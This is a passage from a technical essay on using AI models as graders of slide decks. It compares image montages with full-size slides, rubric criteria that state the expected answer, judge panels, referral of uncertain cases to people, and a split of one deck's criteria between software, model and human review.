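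| Montage, GPT-6 Astra, original | 1920 × 1080 | 18 px | 13 px |

Digits in the montage are no more than about 4 pixels high, except at Astra's "original" setting. In Vohra and Xu's eye test, recent models read only about half of the codes at that height, even in ideal conditions. Gemini's default of 1,120 tokens per image leaves about 93 tokens for each slide in the montage, so each token covers a square as wide as 16 or 17 characters of the footnote.

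The extracted text makes up for this when a criterion concerns wording, but not when it concerns a pasted screenshot or a slight overlap. If a label covers the top 3 points of the footnote, the overlap is 6 pixels high on a full-size slide and 2 pixels high in the newer Claude model's montage.

Zhou and colleagues asked the judge only about severe faults, which are easier to see at small sizes. The average share of slides in which it found none ranged from 54% to 99% across the 24 system configurations, so it distinguished between configurations. But Zhou and colleagues don't give the montage's size or compare the judge's flags with human labels, so the judge's miss rate is unknown.

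On a newer Claude model, a montage uses 3,588 visual tokens, compared with 32,292 for 12 full-size slides. A developer could send a montage for criteria about the whole deck and full-size slides for the other criteria.

### Criteria that state the answer

When the work is a written answer, the judge may not need to see the source document. In GDP.pdf, Garre and colleagues give the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model's response and one criterion at a time. The judge gets neither the PDF nor the expert's reference answer, so the reference can't influence its verdict. Each criterion states what the response must or must not contain. For a question about the revenue slide, a criterion might be "the response gives 2025 revenue as $56 million".

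The expert has already read the document, so the judge only compares two pieces of text. Before using a rubric, the researchers check that a deliberately bad answer fails the most important criterion.

A judge working this way can miss errors the rubric doesn't mention. A response could give the $56 million correctly and then invent a reason for the growth. GDP.xlsx reduces this risk by letting its judge open the workbook and run code to check claims. In 40 of its 70 tasks, the rubric also forbids any item outside the correct set, so the judge can catch additions that a list of required facts would miss. But the judge grades only the written response, not any file the model creates.

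The method is less useful when the deliverable is a chart. A criterion such as "The 2025 bar shows $56 million" gives the judge the right value, but the judge still has to read the bar. Software can read the stored values instead if the chart is native to PowerPoint, but a person or model has to inspect a pasted picture. A layout criterion such as "no text overlaps" has no expected value to write down, so checking it always requires inspecting or measuring the rendered slide.

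### Pairs, panels and referrals

Some designs assume that a judge will misread things and try to limit the effect on grades. Judges in the FOCUS tests, for instance, missed fewer planted errors in pairwise comparison than in single-answer scoring. Model judges can also rank work sensibly even when their scores are wrong. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a case study on advice for rice growers, model judges scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than experts did, but the average across judges largely preserved the experts' ranking of successive drafts. Individual judges differed widely, so relying on one would have been risky.

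Comparisons take more requests than single scores, however. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, so grading each pair in both orders takes 56 requests instead of eight.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict will be right 97% of the time. In *EARS* (2026), four models labelled 1,202 text samples that people had also labelled. Each model was more than 88% accurate, and using their consensus improved precision by 6.3%, at a higher cost. Neither figure transfers directly to slides, where judges may make the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues average two judges for their benchmark scores, which only halves the effect of one judge's error.

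Running one judge several times has similar limits. On VIALS-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but Kimi solved 45% all three times and Astra 63%. Repeated runs could therefore help Kimi more, but they wouldn't help either model much on the roughly one quarter of tasks it failed every time.

A judge can also abstain when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge of factual answers first searches the web, then refers the answer to a person if it is still uncertain. Similarly, a slide judge could enlarge the relevant area, then refer the slide to a person if it is still unsure.

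How often to refer work depends on the cost of a mistake. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs the cost of human review against the cost of an undetected error. If the reviewer is always right, review is worth paying for when the judge's chance of error is higher than

cost of review / cost of an undetected error

The study's experiments used a ratio of review cost to error cost of about 0.64, which would justify review only when the judge had more than about a 64% chance of being wrong. If checking a financial slide costs $5 and a wrong figure costs $200, review is justified once the chance of an error exceeds 2.5%.

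The rule works only if the judge's confidence reflects its accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cheap text judge that passes uncertain cases to a stronger model. When the judges compared prose without a reference, every language model tested performed close to chance but was confident, so few of their errors would have reached a second judge. In Vohra and Xu's tests, Gemini models were similarly overconfident about details lost from photographs.

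### Dividing up one deck

Suppose the revenue slide belongs to a 12-slide results deck, and the grader has the PowerPoint file, the accounts and the brief. The rubric has 12 criteria:

| Criterion | Who decides | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The deck has 12 slides | Software | Count the slides in the file |
| The chart shows 50 for 2024 and 56 for 2025 | Software | Compare the chart's stored values with the accounts |
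| The growth rate in the title is correct | Software | Calculate 56 / 50 − 1 and compare the result with the title |
| The appendix totals are correct | Software | Add up the products for each quarter |
| The bar chart's value axis starts at zero | Software | Read the axis setting, or the rendered axis if the setting is automatic |
| Footnotes are at least 9 points | Software | Query PowerPoint after it has laid out the slide |
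| The deck discloses that 2025 excludes discontinued operations | Model | Check the extracted text |
| Readers can see that disclosure | Model | Inspect the full-size slide |
| No text overlaps or runs off a slide | Model | Inspect each full-size slide, with measurements from software |
| A market-share chart pasted as a picture matches the accounts | Model | Measure the bars with code and compare them with stated values |
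| The reasons given for growth are sound | Person | Review the passages that a model finds in the source files |
| The deck makes a convincing case to the board | Person | Read the deck |

A program that reads chart data from the file can also miss errors. PowerPoint draws a chart from a saved copy of its values, which can differ from the worksheet behind it, so the program should check both. It should also compare hand-typed labels with the stored values. If a bar's stored value is 56 but its label is "65", a program that reads only the stored value will pass the chart.

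If a model decides all 12 criteria and gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will pass 54% of flawless decks. If it decides only four, and the software and the person make no mistakes on the other eight, 81% will pass.

For a benchmark of 200 decks, the person makes 400 decisions, plus 80 more if the grading model refers 10% of its 800 verdicts. A training run with 100,000 decks would need 200,000 human decisions before any referrals, so the developer would probably have to leave the last two criteria out of the reward. Training would then not directly reward improvement on those criteria, and people would need to check samples for signs that the model being trained was getting worse on them.

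Human reviewers should also check a random sample of the verdicts that the grading model didn't refer to them, because those include its confident mistakes. If 300 such verdicts contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. During training, the developer has to repeat the check as the work of the model being trained changes.
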